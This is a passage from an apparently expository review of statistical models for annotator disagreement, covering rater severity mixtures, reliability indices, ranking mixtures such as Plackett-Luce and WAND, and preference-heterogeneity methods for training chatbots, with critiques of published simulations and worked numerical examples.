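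But λ does not measure the absolute distance between the camps. Camps 6 points apart with a standard deviation of 1 have the same λ as camps 0.6 points apart with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the second division would hardly affect anyone's marks. λ also takes little account of the camps' sizes. For camps at −3 and +3 with a variance of 1, it is 3.8 if the split is 50/50 and 4.4 if it is 90/10, so the population with the small minority counts as more polarized.

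### Two camps of 100 annotators

Mignemi and colleagues then compared λ with the ICC in a simulation with 100 annotators and 250 items. Each annotator was equally likely to belong to a harsh camp centred on −3 or a lenient one centred on +3. Variation inside the camps decreased across three settings. The ICC here is the share of variance due to annotators, not items. The last column gives the true λ, which for two equal, well-separated camps at −3 and +3 is 9/(2 × variance inside each camp) − ln 2.

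| Variance inside each camp | 95% interval for the ICC | 95% interval for λ | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952–0.973 | 1.22–6.33 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.948–0.970 | 1.14–10.69 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.945–0.969 | 0.05–31.94 | 44.3 |

Mignemi and colleagues conclude that the ICC did not reflect the differences between the settings because the standard model assumes a bell curve. They add that this assumption may make the model overestimate the variance of severity.

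In this simulation, though, the standard model estimated that variance well. The true standard deviations of severity were 3.16, 3.08 and 3.02, and the model's interval contained the true value each time (2.57 to 3.46 in the third setting). The estimated residual standard deviation was about 0.62, so the annotators' true share of the variance fell only from 0.963 to 0.960. The ICC measures this share, so it barely changed either, and only an index of the shape of the severity distribution could have separated the settings.

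Lambda performed poorly. Its interval for the most polarized setting contains the intervals for the other two settings, misses the true value, and extends almost to zero. An analyst who had only that interval could not rule out that the annotators were barely divided, even though the camps were 6 points apart and the standard deviation within them was about 0.3.

One reason is that λ depends on the density where there are no annotators. The ratings show that the gap between the camps is nearly empty, but not whether the density there is a thousandth or a billionth of the density at the peaks. This uncertainty is harmless because either value would indicate two clear camps.

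The low end of the interval is more worrying, and it may come from averaging the low points. Suppose that in one draw the top of one camp splits into two small peaks with a dip 10% below them. If all three peaks are equally high, the average density at the two low points rises from almost zero to 45% of the peaks' height, and λ falls from 44 to about 0.8. Such splits are plausible here because the fitted concentration was between about 8 and 18, at which a Dirichlet process would on average divide 100 annotators into 21 to 34 groups.

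A developer would learn much more from a plot of the fitted density than from the index λ. In the third setting, Mignemi and colleagues found that 95% of the density lay between −3.7 and −2.3 or between 2.3 and 3.6, which clearly shows two camps.

### What the full mixture improved

Mignemi and Manolopoulou's later simulation tested how well their model estimates individual scores. Each dataset had 500 items and 100 annotators, with either two or four ratings per item, so an annotator rated 10 or 20 items on average. The scores and severities came from one group, two groups or three overlapping groups, on a scale from 1 to 100. For each combination, they generated ten datasets and fitted a model with normal distributions, a semiparametric model with a mixture for items only, and the full mixture. The typical errors (root mean square) in the items' scores were:

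| Ratings per item | Population | Normal model | Mixture for items only | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One group | 2.12 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 2 | Two groups | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| 2 | Three groups | 2.50 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| 4 | One group | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Two groups | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 4 | Three groups | 1.82 | 1.59 | 1.53 |

When there was only one group, the extra flexibility did not reduce accuracy. With three groups and four ratings per item, the full mixture reduced the error in item scores by 16% and the error in severities by 28%. With two ratings per item, the reductions were just 2% and 6%, and the mixture for items only did better on both. Collecting two more ratings per item always helped more than changing the model. This favours spending money on annotators, although a developer who has finished collecting data can only change the model.

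The mixture's advantage was larger when ratings were coarse. Mignemi and Manolopoulou reduced the two-group data to four categories and compared the full mixture with the normal model. With two ratings per item, the error in item scores was 4.85 for the mixture and 6.33 for the normal model. Both errors are more than twice as high as with precise ratings, so the mixture recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using a coarse scale.

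The full mixture also reproduced the shapes of the distributions, even with two ratings per item. Mignemi and Manolopoulou report that the two groups of items and of annotators were clearly visible in the similarity matrices. This was a fairly easy test, since the two groups of annotators were 10 points apart and the standard deviation of the residuals was only about 3.

### ICC errors that do not add up

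In the same simulation, all three models estimated the ICC almost perfectly and equally well. With two groups and two ratings per item, each model's reported error was 0.1% of the true value. The normal model's reported error, however, was 234% of the true value for the severity variance and 28% for the item variance. Mignemi and Manolopoulou suggest these errors don't show up in the ICC because the normal model estimated the residual variance better.

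That explanation can't be right. A variance can't be negative, so an error of 234% must be an overestimate. The estimated severity variance would then be about 109 instead of 32.5. The ICC would be 0.78 instead of 0.89, an error of 12%, if the item variance was also 28% too high, and the error would be 25% if the item variance was 28% too low. The residual variance is too small to make up the difference.

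The reported ICC errors are also almost the same with two ratings per item as with four, although more ratings should have made the estimates more accurate. The most likely explanation is a mistake in revision. An earlier draft used different artificial populations but had nearly identical ICC errors, so perhaps nobody recalculated them. The published text still describes the ICC estimates as equally accurate, and the Mignemi and Manolopoulou erratum corrects only one equation, in the part about coarse ratings.

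The figures for the severity variance may be wrong too. In the 2023 simulation, a normal model estimated the spread of two camps accurately, and there is no obvious reason for it to do so badly here. Another entry is impossible as printed. For the normal model with one group and two ratings per item, the root mean square error in the severity variance is 0.979 and the mean absolute error is 0.110. The first is about 8.9 times the second, but over ten datasets it can be at most 3.2 times.

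This simulation therefore can't show whether the mixture gives a better ICC. A large improvement would be surprising, because the ICC depends only on variances, and a normal model can often estimate these well even when the distribution isn't normal. The errors in individual scores and severities look more plausible, since they grow with the number of groups and shrink with more ratings.

### Strict and lenient teachers in Slovenia

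Both teams also applied their models to essays from the Matura, a national examination for upper secondary schools in Slovenia. An earlier analysis of these data had found that teachers were broadly either strict or lenient. The two new analyses differ on whether such groups exist.

| | Mignemi and colleagues | Mignemi and Manolopoulou |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 18 | 152 |
| Essays | 2,616 | 700 |
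| Teachers per essay | 1 | 2 |
| Average essays per teacher | 145 | 9 |
| Years | 2010–2014 | 2014 |
| Mark analysed | Content, adjusted for language | Whole essay |
| Groups of teachers | Two, weakly separated | One |

In the analysis with 18 teachers, the fitted density had two peaks, one for strict teachers and one for lenient teachers. The mean of λ was 1.87, which makes the peaks about 6.5 times as high as the low point between them. Mignemi and colleagues call this low polarization. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 6.83, so the data are also compatible with a single peak. The positive mean gives little support for two groups of teachers, because λ can't be negative and a few draws with two peaks would make its mean positive even if most draws had one.

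Eighteen teachers are too few to establish the shape of the distribution of severity. Each teacher's severity may be well estimated from 145 essays, but 18 people drawn from a single bell curve can easily form two clumps by chance. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, which studies how to estimate ICCs in such designs, found in a simulation that small numbers of raters were the main source of bias and imprecision. The shape of a distribution is harder to estimate than its variance, so the problem is probably worse for λ than for ICCs.

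Only one teacher marked each essay, so Mignemi and colleagues had to adjust for the language score to separate strict teachers from weak essays. But the same teacher gave that score, and it is a poor measure of how well a student argued. The marks also came from several years. If the essay question was harder in one year, teachers who mostly marked that year's essays would look strict.

The size of the residual term is another reason to doubt the fit. Mignemi and colleagues standardized the marks to a variance of 1 and report a residual term between 0.13 and 0.15. Whether this is a variance or a standard deviation, the language score and the teachers would together explain at least 85% of the variation in content marks. The language effect was only 0.27, so most of that would have to come from differences between teachers.

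Mignemi and Manolopoulou avoided much of this confusion by using two marks per essay. The item variance was 32.7, the severity variance 5.5 and the mean residual variance 13.9, so teachers' severity accounted for only about 10% of the variance. The ICC was 0.627, with an interval from 0.577 to 0.672. They rule out "poor" reliability on Koo and Li's scale because the ICC is a lower bound on the average correlation between two teachers. The average of two teachers' marks would have a reliability of 0.77 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

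The grouping closest to the draws put all 152 teachers in one group and the students in four groups, one of which wrote much weaker essays than the rest. The similarity matrix also showed no sign of separate groups of teachers.

But this analysis could easily have missed two camps. With about nine essays per teacher and the reported variances, the standard error of a teacher's severity would be roughly 1.7 points, while the true severities have a standard deviation of about 2.3. If half the teachers were centred 2 points below the average and half 2 points above it, with enough variation within each camp to match that standard deviation, the estimated severities would still form a single peak. A mixture model can sometimes detect such camps because it accounts for the error in each estimate, but this would take much more data than detecting clearly separate camps.

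Two equal camps of teachers with a total severity variance of 5.5 can be at most 4.7 points apart on the 50-point scale. That gap is about 1.25 times the residual standard deviation, compared with 3.5 times in the simulation where the camps were easy to see. So we can't tell from the model's success in that simulation whether it would have found camps among these teachers.

Choosing the model that predicts best does not determine the number of groups either. Mignemi and Manolopoulou compared their models on the WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, where lower is better. The full mixture scored 56,267, compared with 67,159 for the mixture for items alone, even though the full mixture found one group of teachers. These values are hard to interpret, because a normal model for 1,400 marks with a residual variance of 13.9 should score about 7,700 before the penalty for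 complexity.

The number of groups also changed with the rating scale. When Mignemi and Manolopoulou reduced the same essay marks to four categories, the model found two groups of students instead of four. The students were the same, so at least one of these counts can't be the number of real subgroups. They also report the same ICC of 0.627, with the same interval, for the coarse marks as for the original ones, although the new variances imply about 0.615.

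Neither analysis is good evidence for or against strict and lenient camps, because the first had too few teachers and the second had too few essays per teacher. They also used different marks and summaries, so their results are hard to compare. A better test would be to fit the full mixture to all 6,995 essays from 2014, of which the 700 were a random sample. This would give each teacher around 90 essays and take about two and a half days if computing time grew in proportion.

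## Finding groups of annotators in comparisons and rankings

Mignemi and Manolopoulou's mixture model groups annotators by severity and reliability, but severity cancels out when an annotator compares two answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) make the same point in *BA-DPO* about training a chatbot on comparisons, where changing the reward of both answers in a pair by the same amount does not affect the data. If half of a company's annotators were strict and half were lenient, their comparisons would show a single group.

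Groups in comparison data must therefore differ in how they value the items, and estimating such differences takes much more data than estimating differences in severity. Adding a group of strict annotators to a model requires only one extra parameter, the group's average severity. If the group has its own tastes, the model needs a separate reward for every item. For 100 items, that adds 99 parameters, since only differences between rewards matter and one reward can be set to zero.

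### Can two-way labels reveal reliability?

Differences in reliability still show up in comparisons, because careful annotators pick the better answer more often than careless ones. The Bradley-Terry formula can allow for this by multiplying the reward difference by a separate slope for each annotator. If two answers differ in reward by 1, an annotator with a slope of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and an annotator with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

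Labels with only two categories can identify annotators' reliabilities, though Mignemi and Manolopoulou hold that they can't and therefore treat all annotators as equally reliable in their model. In educational testing, the two-parameter item-response model uses right and wrong answers to estimate a slope for each exam question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. If annotators take the place of questions and chatbot answers take the place of students, the slope measures an annotator's reliability. Cucco and colleagues estimated such slopes for ten people who had only marked comments as racist or not.

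Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label many of the same answers "good" or "bad". Each annotator's impression of an answer is the answer's score plus a random error, and they label it "good" if that impression is above average. The scores have a variance of 1, and the error variances are 0.25 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 4 for Carla.

| Pair | Agreement on labels | Correlation between impressions |
|---|---|---|
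| Ana and Ben | 72% | 0.632 |
| Ana and Carla | 63% | 0.400 |
| Ben and Carla | 60% | 0.316 |

The analyst sees only the labels, but can calculate the correlations between annotators' impressions from their agreement rates if the impressions are normally distributed. The correlation between two annotators' impressions is the product of their correlations with the true scores. The square of Ana's correlation with the true scores is therefore 0.632 × 0.400 / 0.316, or 0.80. Her error variance is 1/0.80 − 1 = 0.25, which is correct.

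Two annotators would not be enough, because one correlation can't determine two reliabilities. The labels also don't determine the units, since doubling every score and error would leave every label unchanged. The analyst therefore has to set the scale. Assuming that everyone is equally reliable does this, but fixing the spread of the item scores also does it and lets the reliabilities vary. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's statement is therefore too strong. Relative reliabilities can be estimated from two-way labels if at least three annotators share enough items, though the estimates will be rough for people who gave few labels.

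A careful annotator with unusual tastes also gets a low slope, because the slope measures how closely an annotator follows scores estimated from everybody's labels. An annotator with the opposite tastes gets a negative slope if the model allows it. A model needs more than one set of scores to distinguish these annotators from careless ones.

### A mixture with two groups

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models gives each group its own rewards for the items. The arithmetic is easier with the exponential of the reward, which Mollica and Tardella (2015) call an item's support in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*. Within a group, the probability that A beats B is A's support divided by the sum of the two supports.

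Suppose there are three answers to the question about lending money to a brother, and two groups of annotators with these supports:

| Answer | Direct group (40% of annotators) | Tactful group (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 2 |
| Gentle | 2 | 8 |
| Vague | 2 | 2 |

The direct group chooses the blunt answer over the gentle one 80% of the time, and the tactful group does so 20% of the time. Overall, 44% of choices go to the blunt answer. A single group with a slight preference for gentleness would produce the same 44%, so one choice per person can't reveal the groups. More generally, anonymous two-way choices can't separate lasting disagreement from chance, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*

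A second choice by the same annotators can reveal the groups. Suppose everyone also compares another blunt answer with another gentle one, and each group chooses the blunt answer at the same rate as before. If there were only one group, 19% of annotators would choose the blunt answer both times. With two groups, 28% would, because people who like bluntness tend to choose it again.

The same logic gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group:

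P(direct group) = 0.4 × D / (0.4 × D + 0.6 × T)

D is the probability that a member of the direct group would make the annotator's choices, and T is the same probability for a member of the tactful group. After one blunt choice, the probability that the annotator belongs to the direct group is 0.32/0.44, or 73%. It rises to 91% after two blunt choices and 98% after three.

In practice, the supports and group sizes are unknown too. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first calculates every annotator's membership probabilities from the current supports. The second re-estimates each group's supports from all the choices, weighted by those probabilities, and sets each group's size to its average membership probability.

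The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from the rest, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = A/(A + B + C) × B/(B + C)

For the ranking "blunt, gentle, vague", this gives a probability of 8/12 × 2/4 = 0.33 in the direct group and 2/12 × 8/10 = 0.13 in the tactful group. The annotator has a 63% chance of belonging to the direct group. For "blunt, vague, gentle", the chance is 87%, because few people in the tactful group would put the gentle answer last. If the annotator had said only that they preferred blunt to gentle, the chance would be 73%. The full ranking can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence from a single choice.

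Mollica and Tardella fit a separate mixture for each possible number of groups and compare the fits. They also recommend checking whether the Plackett-Luce formula suits the data, since a bad fit can distort the apparent groups.

### College applications in Ireland

A Dirichlet process mixture can be fitted without specifying the number of groups in advance. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences*, Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014) applied one to the rankings of all 53,757 people who applied for a college place in Ireland in 2000. Each applicant had ranked up to ten of 533 degree programmes.

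Their model also allows for an unlimited number of programmes, because colleges keep adding new ones. If each group drew its programmes independently, no programme would appear in two groups, and any two applicants who listed the same programme would have to be in the same group. Caron and colleagues therefore draw every group's programmes from a common pool, but let the groups differ in which programmes they include.

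They found 26 groups with more than ten members, which contained all but 177 of the applicants. Some groups shared a subject, such as medicine (1,701 applicants) or law (1,273), and others shared a place, such as Cork (2,086), where applicants listed arts, computing and commerce at the local colleges. Computer science had one group for Dublin and another for the rest of the country. An earlier analysis with a fixed number of groups had also found that subject and place mattered most, but its criterion for choosing that number penalised every extra group, so it could not find small ones.

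Caron and colleagues tested a common belief in Ireland that students chose programmes for their prestige. They reasoned that such students would apply for both medicine and law, which had very high entry requirements. They found no group that did, and concluded that students choose mainly by subject and place. But this test would miss a student who wants to study medicine and ranks the medical schools by prestige. Caron and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which new students said a college's reputation had influenced where they went.

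The grouping itself is convincing, partly because the data are rich. An applicant who ranks ten programmes out of 533 implicitly makes over 5,000 pairwise comparisons, though these are far from independent. All the applicants also chose from the same list. A chatbot annotator who picks one of two answers provides much less information, and may share few items with other annotators.

### Unreliable, or of a different opinion?

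*Bayesian Aggregation of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (Yi, Li and Liu, 2016) presents two models for experts whose rankings conflict. The first, BARCW, assumes the experts share one opinion but differ in reliability. It gives each expert a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, where a lower weight means larger random errors. The second, BARCM, assumes they are equally reliable and uses a Dirichlet process to group them by opinion. Both models also use measured characteristics of the items, so that similar items tend to get similar scores.

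In one application, 13 experts ranked the National Football League's starting quarterbacks for a single week in 2014. BARCW rated seven of the experts as clearly more reliable than the other six. Over the whole season, the seven had an average prediction accuracy of 0.589, compared with 0.550 for the rest. This is good evidence that the weights measured skill, but the check was possible only because football games have results to compare with the predictions.

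The other application had no such check. For a study at Peking University, 69 orthodontists ranked the results of 108 treatments, in nine sets of 12. BARCM divided the orthodontists into 24 groups. The three largest had 19, 9 and 6 members, and the others had at most four each. Yi and colleagues then applied BARCW, which gave high weights to most of the largest group, moderate weights to the next two and low weights to the small ones. They concluded that about half of the orthodontists held one of three opinions, and that the disagreement among the others could be explained by low reliability.

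The low weights are weak evidence for that conclusion. BARCW assumes a single shared opinion, so it gives low weights to people who dissent for any reason. Yi and colleagues had shown this themselves by simulating 69 equally reliable experts, each assigned to one of three groups with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. BARCW gave lower weights to the two smaller groups. On the same data, BARCM correctly identified whether two experts belonged together for 98% to 99% of pairs, although it found between 3.6 and 5.7 groups on average instead of three.

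Yi and colleagues recommend running BARCM first to check for several sizeable groups. That would protect a large minority, but not the 35 orthodontists outside the three main groups. Because each expert ranked nine sets of cases, a better test for those 35 would be to check whether an orthodontist's rankings of eight sets predict their ranking of the ninth better than the majority's opinion does. If so, that orthodontist has a consistent view of their own.

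### The WAND model

Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2018), in *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND*, account for both differing preferences and uninformative rankings in one model. WAND stands for "Weighted Adapted Nested Dirichlet". One Dirichlet process groups the annotators by their preferences. Within each group, a second one groups the items, giving the same support to items the group can't tell apart. Each ranking has a yes-or-no indicator of whether it is informative, and the model treats uninformative rankings as random orderings.

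They considered a continuous weight but rejected it because different combinations of weights and supports fit equally well. For example, squaring every support and halving every weight leaves the fit unchanged. This is the problem of units again, and fixing the average weight within each group would remove it. The yes-or-no indicator is simpler, but it can't describe an annotator who is only somewhat careless.

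In the simulations, the model without the indicator created extra groups for the random rankings. Adding the indicator removed those groups, but the model then tended to classify an annotator as uninformative rather than start a new group.

This tendency can be strong. Suppose one person ranks nine items in a way that fits no existing group. If the ranking is random, that exact order has probability 1/362,880. It has the same probability if the person belongs to a new group, because the model gives every order equal probability until it has data from that group. The relative probability of the two explanations therefore depends only on the prior. With 39 annotators, a concentration of 1 and a 75% prior probability that a ranking is informative, the prior probability is 0.25 for "uninformative" and 0.75 × 1/39, or 0.019, for "informative and in a new group". The odds are 13 to 1 in favour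 of "uninformative", however sincere the person is. A second person with a similar ranking would make a new group much more probable, because one set of supports would then explain both rankings.

Johnson and colleagues applied WAND to data from 1968, when 39 psychologists at the University of Nijmegen ranked nine areas of psychology by how well they suited their own work. The probability of a single group fell from 20% in the prior to nearly zero in the posterior. Two groups were the most probable (43%), followed by three (33%) and four (16%). Earlier studies had found two groups, one favouring quantitative areas such as mathematical and experimental psychology, and the other favouring areas such as clinical and social psychology. The results are therefore strong evidence that there was more than one group, but they leave the number uncertain. This was also an easy test, since psychologists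 who work in different fields should rank the areas differently.

### Unknown groups in chatbot training

Chatbot developers rarely have many people rank the same short list of items. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so only the text of the answers can link them. A language model that learns rewards from text therefore plays the same role as the dental measurements in the orthodontists' data.

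Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the EM algorithm to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. Their method starts with one copy of a chatbot for each supposed type of annotator, and the developer has to choose the number of types. It calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well that type's copy predicts the annotator's choices. It then trains every copy on all the comparisons, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

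Chidambaram and colleagues also ask what kind of data could reveal the types. Suppose half the annotators like bluntness and half dislike it equally, and each makes one choice between two answers. Every pair splits 50/50, exactly as if nobody cared about bluntness. A choice among three answers can tell these populations apart. Let the reward be +2 for the blunt answer, 0 for a moderate one and −2 for the gentle one in the first camp, and the reverse in the second. The first choices would be:

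| Population | Gentle | Moderate | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about bluntness | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |

When annotators form two camps that prefer opposite extremes, hardly anyone chooses the moderate answer from a set of three. A single population that disliked moderate answers could produce the same shares. But that population would also reject the moderate answer in a pair with either extreme, while the two camps would split evenly. More generally, a theorem from econometrics shows that one choice per person determines the whole distribution of tastes, given enough people and sufficiently varied sets of three. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that people's tastes are unrelated to which answers they see. It doesn't identify which annotators have which tastes.

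Three-way choices are necessary only if each annotator makes very few choices, although the published paper's title includes the phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences". Chidambaram and colleagues prove that many varied two-way choices by one person are also enough to determine that person's tastes. The number required grows with the number of features and would be impractically large for a realistic reward model. But sorting people into two groups is easier than learning all their tastes, as the example with the direct and tactful groups showed. Annotators in MultiPref made an average of 136 choices each, excluding ties, so a developer with similar data can look for groups without changing the task.

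All the annotators in the experiments were simulated. In one experiment, they had three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and each made a single choice between phrases from a personality test. This table gives the percentage of choices that the best copy for each personality predicted correctly:

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
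| Types known in advance | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Three-way choices improved EM's results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between EM and training with known types remained. For the third personality, a single model for everyone did better than either version of EM but worse than training with known types.

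The other experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people who answered 32 questions each. Averaged over the countries, the EM method predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.0% for a single model. The method gave larger differences in reward between chosen and rejected answers, but these can grow because a model is more confident rather than more often right. The simulation also drew each person's answers at random from the national results. Real Mexicans who oppose using the army against drug traffickers probably hold related views on other questions, but random sampling removed such links. The only stable differences were therefore between countries, so the experiment can't show whether the method would find groups within them.

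### Three groups of 20 simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They created 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons in total and followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. To find the groups, Gopinadh and colleagues converted the text of each rater's preferred answers into numerical summaries, averaged them, combined the average with the answers' length and sorted the raters into three clusters. They then trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

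| Group | One reward model | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The percentages are accuracies in predicting the choices of raters held out from training. Separate models clearly did better overall, and the single model's overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Gopinadh and colleagues call Mode 1 the majority and the others minorities, and they attribute the single model's poor results to majority dominance. But all three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. More likely, the groups' preferences conflicted, and training one model on all of them produced a compromise that happened to suit one group.

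The claim that separate models narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points is also doubtful. Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 test comparisons per group. Each group's accuracy therefore has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so a change of 6.3 points in the gap could easily be chance. They also don't explain how they assigned the held-out raters to clusters. If they used the same choices that they then predicted, the accuracies for separate models are too high.

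The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This seems to be due more to the method than to the data, because averaging a rater's preferred texts mixes the rater's taste with the topics of the prompts. A mixture model based on the choices should have been able to sort most of the raters, since each made about 16 comparisons and even five can be informative. Suppose both groups follow their preference 85% of the time, and a rater picks the concise answer over the detailed one in four of five comparisons. Those choices are (0.85/0.15)³, or about 180, times as likely from the group that prefers concise answers as from the group that prefers detailed ones.

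### When the groups are known

Some methods start with groups that the developer already knows, such as annotators from different countries. The best known is MaxMin-RLHF, which Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) describe and extend in *SharedRep-RLHF*. It trains a reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. (It can also find groups by clustering if they are unknown.)

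Mukherjee and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with two groups they constructed: a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The minority got much worse results when it made up less than about 20% of the population, because its reward model had too little data. Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that all groups care about the same few traits and differ only in the weight they give each one. The method learns the traits from everyone's data, so a small group's data only has to determine its weights. If a reward has 1,000 parameters and there are five traits, that means estimating five weights instead of 1,000 parameters. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. The advantage should shrink if a minority cares about something that nobody else does, since the shared traits would then barely reflect it.

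Both methods have a deeper problem because comparisons don't determine the level of a group's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged but could alter which group has the lowest reward. Some convention has to set the level, and the chatbot's behaviour then depends on it. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest *regret* when they merge their copies into one chatbot. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having a chatbot trained for it alone, and adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't change that difference. In their poll experiment, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

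A developer might prefer to maximise the average reward over all groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with more than three groups, any method like DPO that is sure to achieve this with enough data must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. This holds even if every group labels every comparison. A developer can avoid discarding data by training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and using the averages to relabel the comparisons.

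### Differences along declared directions

Ferrara and colleagues avoid groups altogether. Their method, BA-DPO, assumes that annotators share one set of rewards and differ only in how much they favour an attribute that the developer names in advance, such as length. Each annotator has a single number, θ, for that attribute:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r_A − r_B + θ × (attribute of A − attribute of B)

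The attribute is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, and θ is 1.5 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Ana chooses the long answer 82% of the time and Ben 62%. These percentages would be the same if long answers deserved an extra reward of 1 and θ were 0.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link the annotators, the data determine the differences between their values of θ but not the average. If everyone likes long answers, the developer can't tell from the choices whether length is a merit or a shared bias, and has to decide how to treat it, for example by keeping the chatbot's answers as long as they were before training.

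BA-DPO was tested on simulated and real annotators. In the simulation, 60 artificial annotators with built-in biases voted on chatbot answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. The chatbot initially used the different kinds of names equally often, but after ordinary DPO it used the favoured kind 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, with 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO produced, with no loss in judged quality.

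The result on MultiPref doesn't show whether those annotators belong to groups. BA-DPO could help to find out, because θ has much the same role in comparisons as severity has in ratings. Like severity, θ is one number per annotator, and its average can't be separated from the items' scores. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's Dirichlet process mixture could be applied to θ with little change, to test whether people who like long answers and people who like short ones form separate groups or lie along a continuous range.

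## What data can separate stable differences from random error

Every method for grouping annotators relies on some of their disagreement being stable. Whether a developer can check this depends on how they collected the labels. If each label is an anonymous choice between two answers, no number of labels is enough to check it without strong assumptions about how people choose.

### Two worlds with the same data

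Two hypothetical populations of annotators compare answer A with answer B. In the first, half the annotators always choose A and the other half always choose B. In the second, every annotator chooses by tossing a coin. Both populations split 50/50, and in both, two different annotators picked at random disagree half the time.

The two populations differ when the same annotator judges the same pair twice: annotators in the first never contradict themselves, while those in the second do so half the time.

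The same comparison works for less extreme populations. Let p be the probability that a particular annotator chooses A, and let m be the average of p over all annotators. Two different annotators disagree if one chooses A and the other chooses B, which has probability 2m(1 − m). An annotator who answers twice, independently each time, gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of this over annotators is 2m minus twice the average of p². Since the average of p² equals m² plus the variance of p, the two disagreement rates are:

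between annotators = 2m − 2m²

within annotators = 2m − 2m² − 2 × variance of p

The gap between them is therefore twice the variance of annotators' choice probabilities. It is 50 percentage points in the first population, where the variance is 0.25, and zero in the second.

The direct and tactful groups from the lending example fall in between. The direct group (40% of annotators) chose the blunt answer over the gentle one 80% of the time, and the tactful group did so 20% of the time. Two different annotators disagree 49.3% of the time, but an annotator who answers twice disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The gap is 17.3 points, and the variance is half of that, 0.086.

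The formula fails if the second answer isn't independent of the first. If 30% of the coin-tossers remember and repeat their first answer, disagreement within annotators falls from 50% to 35%. The formula then gives a variance of 0.075, although nobody in this population has a lasting preference.

Annotators can also change their standards between the two occasions, which has the opposite effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, but with their own first scores at only 0.579 and 0.419. The annotators had probably changed how they used the scale. Another possible cause is that the texts seem to have been chosen based on how far apart the annotators' first scores were. Texts picked for large disagreements tend to be ones where somebody's first score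 was unusual, which lowers every correlation involving the first scores. A developer should therefore randomly choose which items to repeat.

### One rating per annotator and item

Ratings have the same limitation. A single rating combines the annotator-by-item interaction with occasion error. Rating more answers doesn't separate them, because each new answer adds a new interaction and a new error.

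The variances can't be separated either. Comparing two ratings reveals the variance of whatever parts they have in common:

| Two ratings with | Parts in common |
|---|---|
| the same item, different annotators | item effect |
| the same annotator, different items | severity |
| the same annotator and item, different occasions | item effect, severity, interaction |

Only the last row includes the interaction. In the earlier example, interaction and occasion error together had a variance of 3. Without repeats, that variance could be all interaction, all occasion error or any mixture. With repeats, the developer can subtract one rating from the other, which cancels everything except occasion error, so the error variance is half the average squared difference. If the average squared difference is 2, the error variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 2.

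Even when each annotator rates each answer only once, the ratings can reveal tastes that several annotators share. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split over bluntness, an answer of bluntness v got an average rating of 0.4v. Ratings from the larger camp differ from this average by 0.6v and those from the smaller camp by −1.4v, plus random error. These deviations are therefore positively correlated between annotators in the same camp and negatively correlated between annotators in different camps. The covariances cancel exactly over all pairs of annotators, so an agreement index does not detect them. A grouping model can detect them because it uses the covariance of each pair separately.

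This works only if occasion errors are independent between annotators and other people share the taste. A preference that only Ana holds can't be distinguished from error unless she rates the same answer again. One could also model tastes as depending on measurable features such as length, but any preference unrelated to those features would then count as error.

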